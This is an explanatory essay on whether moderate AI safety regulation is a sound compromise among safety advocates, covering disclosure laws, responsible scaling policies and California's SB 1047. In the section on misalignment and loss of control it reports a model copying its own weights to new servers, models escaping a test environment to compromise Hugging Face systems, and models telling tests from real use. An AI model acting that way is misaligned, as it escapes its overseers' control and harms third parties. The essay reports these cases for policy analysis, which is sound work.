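# Whether moderate AI safety regulation is a reasonable compromise among safety advocates

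## What moderate regulation means, and what safety advocates want it to prevent

Moderate AI safety regulation sets binding rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models but lets them keep building. A developer may have to publish its safety plans, report accidents, or let an outside body inspect its practices. Safety advocates, meaning the researchers, organisations and policymakers whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, disagree about whether to support such rules. Usually the strongest law on offer would reduce only some of the danger. Supporting it may bring the best protection available, but it may also use up the attention of a legislature that will not return to the subject for years.

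The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* argued for accepting a 2024 California safety bill, which the governor later vetoed. Aaronson wrote that the legislature seemed unlikely to produce anything better, and that lawmakers could always pass a better bill once someone worked out what it should contain. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* was less confident that a better bill would follow. Its writers hoped that lawmakers would build on SB 1047 but feared that they would neglect AI in later sessions, believing that the bill "took care of all that".

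Most AI law is outside this dispute. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems. Safety advocates care mainly about the bills that address catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

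### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. Someone who wants to release a pathogen might ask a model for the laboratory steps that a trained virologist would know. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments.

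Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. In a harmless case from the same report, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, going to that spot had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. Nobody had attacked the system or given it a bad instruction. Advocates worry about the same kind of error in a system that can write software, run experiments and mislead the people who check it.

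Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whatever the cause. If a model copies itself to computers that its developer does not run, switching off the original achieves little. In one laboratory study, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) as its own, and it copied them to new servers when it had the chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops in December 2025, judged the systems of that time incapable of causing a real loss of control and noted that experts disagree widely about whether it will ever happen. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a more serious episode in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that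 hosts AI models. The escape fell well short of loss of control, but it did not happen in an exercise staged to test whether models would escape.

The three dangers overlap. Loss of control can begin with a misaligned system that resists shutdown or with a person who orders a system to evade its overseers. But the dangers require different tests. A test for misuse measures what a model can help a person do, while a test for misalignment has to measure what the model does when it is free to choose, and models now regularly distinguish tests from real use. The evidence is also uneven. AI-assisted cyberattacks have been documented, whereas the case for loss of control rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. The report calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

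### Measures, from weakest to strongest

Voluntary commitments are promises that no authority can enforce. American frontier developers made a set of them in 2023, after hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). Many developers have since published safety frameworks that describe how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

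Disclosure laws make publication compulsory. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) distinguishes transparency, where a company publishes information for anyone to read, from reporting, where the information goes to a government agency. Publication lets academics and campaigners check the material, while an agency can receive trade secrets and security details that should stay private. A company can obey a disclosure law by disclosing that it makes very little effort, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected to California's 2025 disclosure law, SB 53, for this reason. Nothing in the law stops a company from publishing that it does essentially nothing about these risks, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), and a company can drop a commitment by posting a new version of its policy.

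Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. OpenAI disclosed the July escape to the public and to the European AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose models. Such rules cover only what they define as a serious incident, and the authority receives the report after the incident has happened.

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's safety practices. Winter and Bullock would have auditors judge both whether a company's policies are adequate and whether the company follows them. An auditor who checks only compliance will pass a company that follows inadequate policies. Developers who choose and pay their own auditors can also look for a lenient one.

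A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and liability makes the developer pay if it doesn't. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047 was somewhat weak, because in practice prosecutors could use it only after something very bad had happened, and companies worth billions might fight them for years. He still wanted the governor to sign the bill.

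Schuett and colleagues would class such a duty as a principle rather than a rule, which might prescribe a particular test protocol. Rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they adapt less well, become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, while regulators build up expertise. That advice depends on the supervision, because without it a vague duty is close to a voluntary commitment until someone sues.

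A power to block releases lets an official stop a particular model from reaching the public. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays Reuters reporting that Senate negotiators were drafting such a power in September 2026, together with a duty of care, and that the draft would have let a company challenge a refusal in federal court.

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may not proceed until a regulator approves, whereas a government with a blocking power must find grounds to refuse. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how licensing could work. Before a large training run, the developer would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do for their plants. A regulator could later withhold approval for release if independent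 tests went badly.

A pause stops the training of more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met, while a ban has no end date or ends only when someone proves the technology safe. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the organisation Evitable, wants governments to enforce worldwide limits on what AI systems can do, and thinks the surest method would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Agreement on the goal still leaves much undecided. For example, the essay *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* presents the case for being able to hold development back as quite strong, but expresses serious doubts about doing so in practice, above all between countries.

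Moderate regulation ranges from disclosure requirements to a duty of care. It also includes a government power to block releases, if the government uses it only occasionally. Licensing is harder to classify because its effect depends on how many applications the regulator grants, and could be anything from little change to a ban.

### Which developers, and at what moment

A safety law has to identify the few companies it is meant to cover. The common method is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the rules apply. Belfield explains that governments would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, and by then a thief may already have the weights. Compute can be measured in advance. By 2024, 10^26 operations had become a common standard. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used 2 ×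 10^25, a fifth of that.

The proxy holds only while gains in capability come from more computation. Belfield states this as an assumption and grants that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the scheme. Cost thresholds have the same problem. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, and Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete. They would let an agency write and update the definition, but an unelected body would then decide whom the law binds. An earlier draft of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and the bill's sponsors probably added the cost figure to reassure small companies.

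A revenue threshold applies to the company instead of the model. It exempts small firms without anyone having to count operations. It also avoids a problem with the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to models. When a company modifies an existing model, it is often unclear whether the result is a new model with duties of its own. But a revenue threshold also exempts a firm with little revenue and a very capable model.

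Laws also differ in when they apply, which may be before or during training, during internal deployment (the developer's own use of the model inside the company) or at release. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a means of full shutdown before training, and to assess the model before using or releasing it. SB 53 treats internal use separately. Summaries of the risk assessments for internally used models go to the state's emergency services office in confidence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

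The timing of a check matters because the dangers arise at different points. Unless someone steals the model, outsiders can misuse it only after release, so a check at release catches much of that danger. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the check has to come before release because the developer cannot recall the copies. A misaligned model can do damage before release. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, when a rule that begins at release would not have applied.

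### Four positions among safety advocates

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, by which they mean AI able to outcompete humanity as a whole. They write in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that policies that do not target superintelligence directly "will predictably fail at addressing these risks". They are discussing a proposed ban on new American data centres, and argue that companies would respond by improving their algorithms, using the centres they already have, or moving abroad. They do not discuss disclosure laws, but the same reasoning applies, because a company that publishes its safety framework can still build superintelligence. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, also complains that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from superintelligence, and that policy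 groups do not tell them because they are anxious about their respectability. That is a weak reason to oppose a disclosure bill, since an advocate can support the bill and describe the danger in full.

Other people who have called for a halt accept partial regulation in the meantime. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A year later, he supported SB 1047 as "a bare minimum for effective regulation" (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). An advocate gives up little by endorsing a modest bill when no stronger bill competes with it, although a year of staff time spent drafting one is a real expense. *Treaties Regulations and Research Can Be Complements* argues that domestic regulation and international treaties rely on overlapping capacities, because a government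 that cannot tell who is training what can enforce neither. Lawmakers who pass a small law may still not pass a larger one, since having the capacity to enforce it will not by itself make them do so.

Winter and Bullock favor light, targeted rules on their merits. Their strategy, "radical optionality", is to avoid heavy regulation for now while governments spend almost without limit on information, expert staff and flexible legal powers. They cite the record of early regulation, such as Congress's 1992 law on home taping, most of which the personal computer soon made obsolete. Bad rules are also hard to remove. Winter and Bullock consider a moratorium bad policy, but they urge its supporters to back transparency and reporting laws too, because in April 2026 they saw no realistic chance of anything more sweeping soon. By their own account, building a capable agency takes years and AI may improve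 faster than institutions expect. A government that followed their plan could therefore be well informed and still act too late.

The last group also fears catastrophe but expects regulation to go wrong. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines a conversation between Alice, an employee at an AI company, and her manager. Alice has spent two months looking into a possible danger and found nothing. Her manager orders her to drop it and work only on compliance with a new safety law, or lose her job. The essay predicts that real cases will be far more widespread and only a little better hidden, and compares them with institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. The story shows how regulation could cause harm, but not how often it would. It is also a stronger argument against detailed testing rules, which can take up a safety team's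 time, than against requiring a company to publish a document it already has. When *AI Regulation Is Unsafe* raised related worries, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that supporters of regulation know perfectly well how governments fail and how industries capture their regulators, and that critics need to engage with supporters' reasons for backing it anyway. A LawAI commentary similarly argues that other critics' objections to SB 1047 may be accurate, but that no law is perfect and this one was far better than the average AI bill.

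### Two meanings of compromise

In one sense, a compromise is a bargain in which safety advocates and people who oppose regulation or want less of it each give something up. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered a draft federal framework that would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, a step known as preemption. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A few days later, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats in Congress as divided between deals of this kind and sweeping regulation. The Senate draft of September 2026 similarly offered a duty of care and a blocking power in exchange for overriding state laws.

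In the other sense, a compromise is a common programme, a set of measures that advocates with different final aims can all support. Someone who wants a ban and someone who wants light rules may both want incident reports, for different reasons, and neither has to concede anything to the industry to support them. A bargain is judged by whether the gain justifies the concessions, while a common programme is judged by whether working on it leaves each member free to pursue their other aims.

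A single bill can be both a common programme and a bargain, as SB 53 was. Civil society groups, labour organisations, AI safety groups and the developer Anthropic all backed it. During its passage through the legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and withheld risk assessments of internally used models from the public.

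## 2023: a pause, or rules that tighten as models grow more capable

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

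Apart from the pause, for which the letter is remembered, most of the requests in it would count as moderate regulation. The signatories asked for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, a system of audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the six months to write shared protocols that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a much stricter test than the "reasonable care" in SB 1047 a year later. The signatories did not say what should happen if the six months ended without such protocols.

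On 30 May a second text appeared, only one sentence long. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders of Meta. The statement proposed no policy, so the head of an AI company could sign it and continue training models. Even developers now accepted the risk that advocates described, but advocates still had to agree on how to address it.

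### Measures that experts supported

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had already begun looking for common ground. Between 26 April and 8 May, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed 51 of the 92 people they had invited, all of whom they considered leading experts at AI laboratories, universities and civil society groups. Respondents used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) to rate up to 50 statements about what laboratories should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

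The average rating across all 50 statements was 1.39. For seven of them, 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat. These included risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models, limits on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. Respondents also supported having a laboratory pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, rating that statement 1.6 on average. Laboratory staff rated it 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, although the gap was not statistically significant in so small a sample.

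Respondents were less keen on informing governments in advance. Registering large training runs with a government scored 1.1, and notifying one before deployment scored 0.9. Schuett and colleagues speculate that respondents did not know which "appropriate state actor" the statement on registration meant. But the statement on reporting accidents used the same vague phrase and scored 1.7, so some respondents may have preferred to inform a government only after an accident. Treating internal deployment like external deployment scored only 1.0, though it would have mattered in the Hugging Face incident three years later.

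The sample can't show what AI researchers generally thought. Nearly half the respondents, 25 of 51, worked at AI laboratories. The researchers picked the invitees and concede they probably favoured people they knew, and those who answered may have differed from those who did not. The statements were also abstract. Someone who agrees that laboratories should commission audits has not said who should pick the auditor or what should happen after a bad result. The researchers also didn't ask for reasons or specify when a laboratory should adopt each practice. Since all the statements concerned what laboratories should do, a respondent could strongly agree with every one and still oppose any law requiring those practices.

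### A proposal for law

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out what such a law might contain. Its contributors came from think tanks and universities as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. Like Belfield, they worried that dangerous abilities may be discovered only after training. They also argued that nobody can reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and that models spread quickly. Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

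The proposal starts with safety standards, which developers, independent experts and governments would work out together and legislators could later make binding. Governments would also need insight into developers' work, through registration, mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. The mildest form of enforcement is for companies to certify themselves, which Anderljung and colleagues considered unlikely to be enough. A stronger form would let an authority investigate developers, name offenders publicly and fine them. The strongest would require a developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model widely, and perhaps before building one. Anderljung and colleagues compare a licence for release to drug approval. A licence for development would also cover dangers that arise before release, and it has precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States, for example,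 need a special certificate even for test flights.

Restrictions would tighten with the assessed risk. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology would need no extra restrictions. An assistant that can read the scientific literature as well as a person but cannot produce new ideas might need close monitoring for a year. If an assistant could help to invent vaccines and predict which pathogens would escape them, the developer would have to screen customers and block some uses. If a system could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

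Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments begin at once with standards and reporting. They did not want to license the models of 2023, and thought licensing would be justified only for the riskiest activities, when evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that premature rules might lock in a poor early understanding of the technology, burden safety research or strengthen the largest companies, and that a regulator without its own experts would depend on the industry it supervised. Their programme was moderate and could later become strict, but a regulator would need good tests to know when to tighten the rules, and by their own account such tests were at an early stage.

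### Objections to a pause

Some people who took the danger seriously opposed the pause. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) makes one of the most thorough cases against it. Belrose argues that researchers learn to align AI systems by testing methods on real models and correcting what goes wrong, and that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They mostly did theoretical work, and Belrose thinks little of it held up.

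The comparison with the years before 2020 is imperfect, because a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4 to study. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that people could already learn a huge amount from existing models. Belrose would answer that GPT-4 was already quite well aligned, so researchers had little left to learn from it. That answer depends on treating "jailbreaks", tricks for getting a model to say harmful things, as a separate problem from alignment.

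Belrose also objects that chips could keep improving during a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, developers would get 16 times as much computing power for their money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty years. Capabilities might then jump, leaving researchers little time to notice and correct a misaligned system. A six-month pause, the minimum the letter asked for, would add only about 15%, so the objection hardly applies to it. It is a strong objection to a long pause that leaves chip development alone.

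A pause in Western countries alone would also push research to places with laxer rules, and Belrose doubted that governments would agree on a global one. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023), includes a related objection, that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause and would lose ground to the rest. A binding treaty would address both objections, but Belrose thought the institutions needed to enforce one would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely.

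Karnofsky wanted a global pause but shared some of these doubts. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced AI soon and on something like the current path. If everyone had agreed with him, the world would have stopped improving general AI capabilities, including the hardware and algorithms behind them. But a campaign for such a pause might lead to something much narrower. One possible result was a ban by Congress, with broad public support, on training runs above a compute threshold. He thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on chips, because it would show other countries how seriously Americans took the threat. Another was a pause that a president imposed by executive orders and the next administration would probably cancel, which he thought would be bad. He had little confidence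 in either judgment, but they show how much his view of a partial measure depended on its political support.

One reader cited surveys suggesting that the public would back a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that this support would survive a ban on better hardware, which might effectively dismantle a company like the chip designer Nvidia.

### Responsible scaling policies

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) offered a way to agree on when to stop without requiring an immediate pause. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines it as a policy in which a developer states in advance which capabilities it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and at what point it would have to stop scaling up or deploying models until the safeguards improved. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, helped develop the idea and expected from the start that voluntary commitments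 would be insufficient.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model that reached the third level, for example by giving substantial help with biological weapons, would require security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal its weights and a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic had not yet defined the fourth level but promised to do so before training models beyond the third. Critics noticed this gap, and a participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* described the policy as "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions".

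Karnofsky described RSPs as a "robustly good compromise" with people who saw the risks differently. People who consider catastrophe far-fetched and people who expect safety research to keep up can both accept a rule that takes effect only if a model turns out to be dangerous. Once they agree that some discovery would justify a pause, they can argue about which one. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

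The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped refine responsible scaling policies (RSPs), estimated in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that very good RSPs, well implemented, might cut the risk by a factor of ten. He added that people could reasonably object to the word "responsible" if private companies still imposed a 1% risk of extinction on everyone. He thought a durable global pause covering hardware would reduce the risk further but would be costly and politically difficult. His support for RSPs depended on his belief that they made effective regulation more likely, and he would have had "significant reservations" if he had believed the opposite.

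Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) explains how company policies might become law. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. In his plan, laboratories first commit to stop at set capability levels, and governments then make those commitments compulsory for all. He thought a government could easily act when, say, 80% of companies followed a standard and the rest ignored it. He also argued that early successes would help advocates politically, citing research which found that American presidents who win votes in Congress gain influence over later votes.

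The plan relies on the difference between testing what a model can do and testing what it would choose to do. Hubinger thought that careful engineers could make capability tests reliable, but that nobody yet knew how to test a model's choices well. While models were too weak to take over, capability tests would be enough. Before that changed, researchers would have to learn to read a model's internal workings well enough to rule out deception, and governments would have to require models to pass such a test before further scaling. If researchers failed, scaling would stop. A law with that condition would be far from moderate, but companies would be agreeing to it years before it restricted them. Hubinger saw this as one of the plan's advantages.

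The most detailed attack came from Simeon Campos, who had spent months studying safety standards in other dangerous industries. He posted *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) under the name simeon_c. In those industries, a company first states how much risk is acceptable and then shows that its risk is below that level. American rules, for instance, require nuclear reactors to be designed so that core damage is expected no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had written only that a third-level model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, and that the word was too vague for anyone to hold the company to it.

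Campos thought the risks should be estimated even if precise figures would be spurious for systems that nobody understands. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also lacked data on rare accidents, and they improved their estimates by making them repeatedly. When Campos asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the annual probability that a third-level system would cause extinction, several put it above 1% and some as high as 5%, but these were informal guesses from people he knew.

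Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which would let a company continue past its own limits if it feared that less careful competitors would otherwise get ahead. He argued that every developer thinks of itself as one of the good ones, so the clause "kills commitments". Anthropic's version applied only in an extreme emergency. Supporters could say that a company which stops alone may achieve little if its rivals carry on, but that is a reason to bind all the companies by law. The dispute is then again about whether company policies make such a law more likely.

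Campos thought they would not. Companies would lobby for a weak version, and policymakers would struggle to tell it from an ambitious one because the difference lay in technical details. Dangerous models might arrive before anyone could revise the rules. He asked advocates to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state plainly that they did not recommend them as public policy. A commenter on Christiano's post argued more harshly that the policies created a perception of safety and supported regulatory capture.

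Karnofsky had anticipated the worry that RSPs would displace regulation. He wrote that if politicians wanted strict rules, they would treat the industry's standards as a minimum, and if they did not, having conditional pauses in those standards would be a major benefit. He treated the political demand for regulation as fixed, whereas Campos feared that RSPs would reduce it by convincing officials that the companies had the problem under control.

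In a comment on Campos's post, Hubinger agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient. He thought their real disagreement was over whether an early law makes a better one easier to pass, and he expected new chances to legislate "in rapid succession" as AI became more important to the economy. He was at least partly right at the state level, because California legislators returned to the subject with SB 53 the year after the veto of SB 1047.

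### What became of the policies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. Legislators and regulators then used the frameworks as a model for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

In February 2026, however, Anthropic withdrew what most readers had taken for a promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models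 were available by the time such studies ended. Without clear evidence of danger, Anthropic had a weak case for asking others to act, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Its policy now separates the safeguards it will maintain regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps the separate recommendations.

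According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's main justification is that stopping alone would let less responsible developers take the lead, which is very nearly the reasoning Campos had warned about. They also note that the second version of the policy, in 2024, had already widened the escape clause from extreme emergencies to any case in which a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They first reacted negatively to the 2026 change, but came to think it better than leaving in place a promise the company would probably not honour, partly because the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy requires regular public reports on overall risk, including the risk from some models that only Anthropic's staff use, although the company still largely grades itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible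 Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

Hubinger's plan has therefore been about half carried out. Companies adopted policies and governments wrote parts of them into law, but the American laws mainly require developers to publish frameworks, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to stop at a set capability level. A reviewer of Hubinger's post wrote at the start of 2025 that the plan looked worse than before, because most companies seemed unlikely to adopt reasonable policies in time and lasting regulation seemed unlikely to follow. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the plan's second step. The history doesn't fully vindicate Campos either, because nobody has shown that legislators would have passed something stricter without the policies, and Anthropic's account of the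 political climate suggests another reason why they did not. The leading laboratories did not call for a slower pace until autumn 2026.

### Stepping stone or substitute

The dispute between Hubinger and Campos applies to weak laws as much as to company policies. The stepping-stone argument is that a weak law makes a strong one more likely, because officials gain experience, reports reveal problems that justify further rules, and companies that already comply have less reason to resist. Under the substitution argument, legislators consider the subject closed once a weak law passes, companies point to their compliance, and the public stops asking for more, so the weak law takes the strong one's place.

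A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the substitution effect must be before advocates should reject a weak law. Suppose a weak law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a strong law by 10, and that the strong law would replace the weak one, so their effects don't add. If advocates reject the weak law, it fails and the strong one has a 20% chance of passing. If they accept it, the strong one later passes with probability *p*.

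Holding out is worth, on average:

0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 0 = 2 percentage points

Accepting the weak law is worth:

*p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 + 9*p* percentage points

Accepting is better when 1 + 9*p* > 2, which means *p* > 1/9, or about 11%.

Substitution alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to hold out for the strong law. In this example, the weak law could reduce the strong law's chances from 20% to 12% and still be worth accepting. The result depends on how much less the weak law cuts the risk than the strong one. If the weak law cut it by only a tenth of a point, the strong law would have to keep a chance of about 19%, so almost any substitution would make the weak law not worth accepting. If the weak law cut the risk by 2 points, it would match the entire expected benefit of holding out, so accepting it could not be worse. Hubinger's position implies that *p* is above 20%, while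 Campos would put it much lower, at least for a law that misled officials about the risk. Neither gave a figure for *p*, and no one has measured it.

The calculation leaves out time, so it does not count the protection that a weak law passed this year would give people while they wait for a strong one. If dangerous models may arrive soon, as Campos argues, *p* is lower because legislators may have no second chance. But holding out is also worth less if the strong law is not ready to pass. If the strong law's chance of passing in time fell from 20% to 10%, holding out would be worth 1 point, the same as the weak law alone.

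It also leaves out what governments learn. Anderljung and colleagues wanted reporting to come early because regulators who do not understand an industry write bad rules for it. An agency that has spent three years reading incident reports might write a better strong law. If that law cut the risk by 12 points instead of 10, accepting the weak law would be the better choice whenever *p* exceeded about 9%. Building federal capacity is partly an attempt to make better laws like this possible.

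The weak law might also do harm, which the example leaves out. If it raised the risk by 1 point through false reassurance until a strong law replaced it, accepting it would be worth 11*p* − 1, and *p* would have to exceed 27%. Advocates who expect that much harm should support the weak law only if they think it makes the strong one more likely than holding out would.

Finally, advocates can veto a weak law in the model, but they seldom have that power in practice. If a weak law will pass whatever they do, opposing it does not restore the strong law's 20% chance, and they may lose the opportunity to improve the text.

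## 2024: California's SB 1047, its amendments and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Before the veto, safety advocates had to decide how much of the bill they could give up and still support it.

The bill's three sponsors did not all want the same thing from it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund worried mainly about catastrophe. Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit, wanted a public computing cluster called CalCompute, where academics could train models without raising money from investors. Scott Alexander's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* (2024), which draws on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, reports that someone apparently struck a deal to combine the two aims in one bill. The third sponsor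 was Encode Justice, a youth organisation.

### What a developer would have had to do

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency would have set the operations threshold. Only the legislature could have changed the dollar threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

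The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties (a term it did not define) from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime, and other grave harms of comparable severity. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

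Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations that will cost $150 million. Before starting, it must protect the model against skilled thieves and be able to shut down the training and every copy it controls. It must also write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework, that explains how the company will test for critical harm, how the tests allow for later changes to the model, and when the company would order a shutdown. It must publish a redacted copy and put senior staff in charge of following the protocol.

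When training ends, the company's engineers want to use the model to write software. Even this internal use goes beyond training and evaluation, so the company must first assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It must keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Suppose the tests show that the model gives a novice real help with a dangerous virus, and that filters block most of this help. If an unreasonable risk remains, the company may neither use the model nor release it. But the company makes that judgment itself, and no official has to approve the release. The company has up to 30 days after the release to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance.

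Under the bill, an outside auditor examines the company every year from 2026. If someone steals the model's weights and the theft raises the risk of a critical harm, the company has 72 hours to tell the attorney general. A customer who fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on new data, takes on the same duties as the company only if the customer spends more than $10 million and uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

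Suppose attackers use the model to black out a city and cause $600 million of damage. The attorney general can sue, and the court decides whether the company took reasonable care by considering how good its protocol was, whether the company followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks. The fine cannot exceed 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation ($15 million here) or 30% for a later one, but damages could be far larger. If a whistleblower instead reveals that the company skipped its tests, but nobody has been harmed and no danger is imminent, the company pays no fine. The attorney general can still ask a court to order it to comply.

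In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sums up most of these duties as having a policy, telling the state what it is and following it. His summary omits the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which would have applied regardless of a company's own policy.

### From the first draft to the final text

As introduced by Wiener, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) differed from the final bill in most of its important parts.

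| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million, or a large enough fine-tune of such a model |
| Exemption for safe models | A developer that could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities escaped most duties | None |
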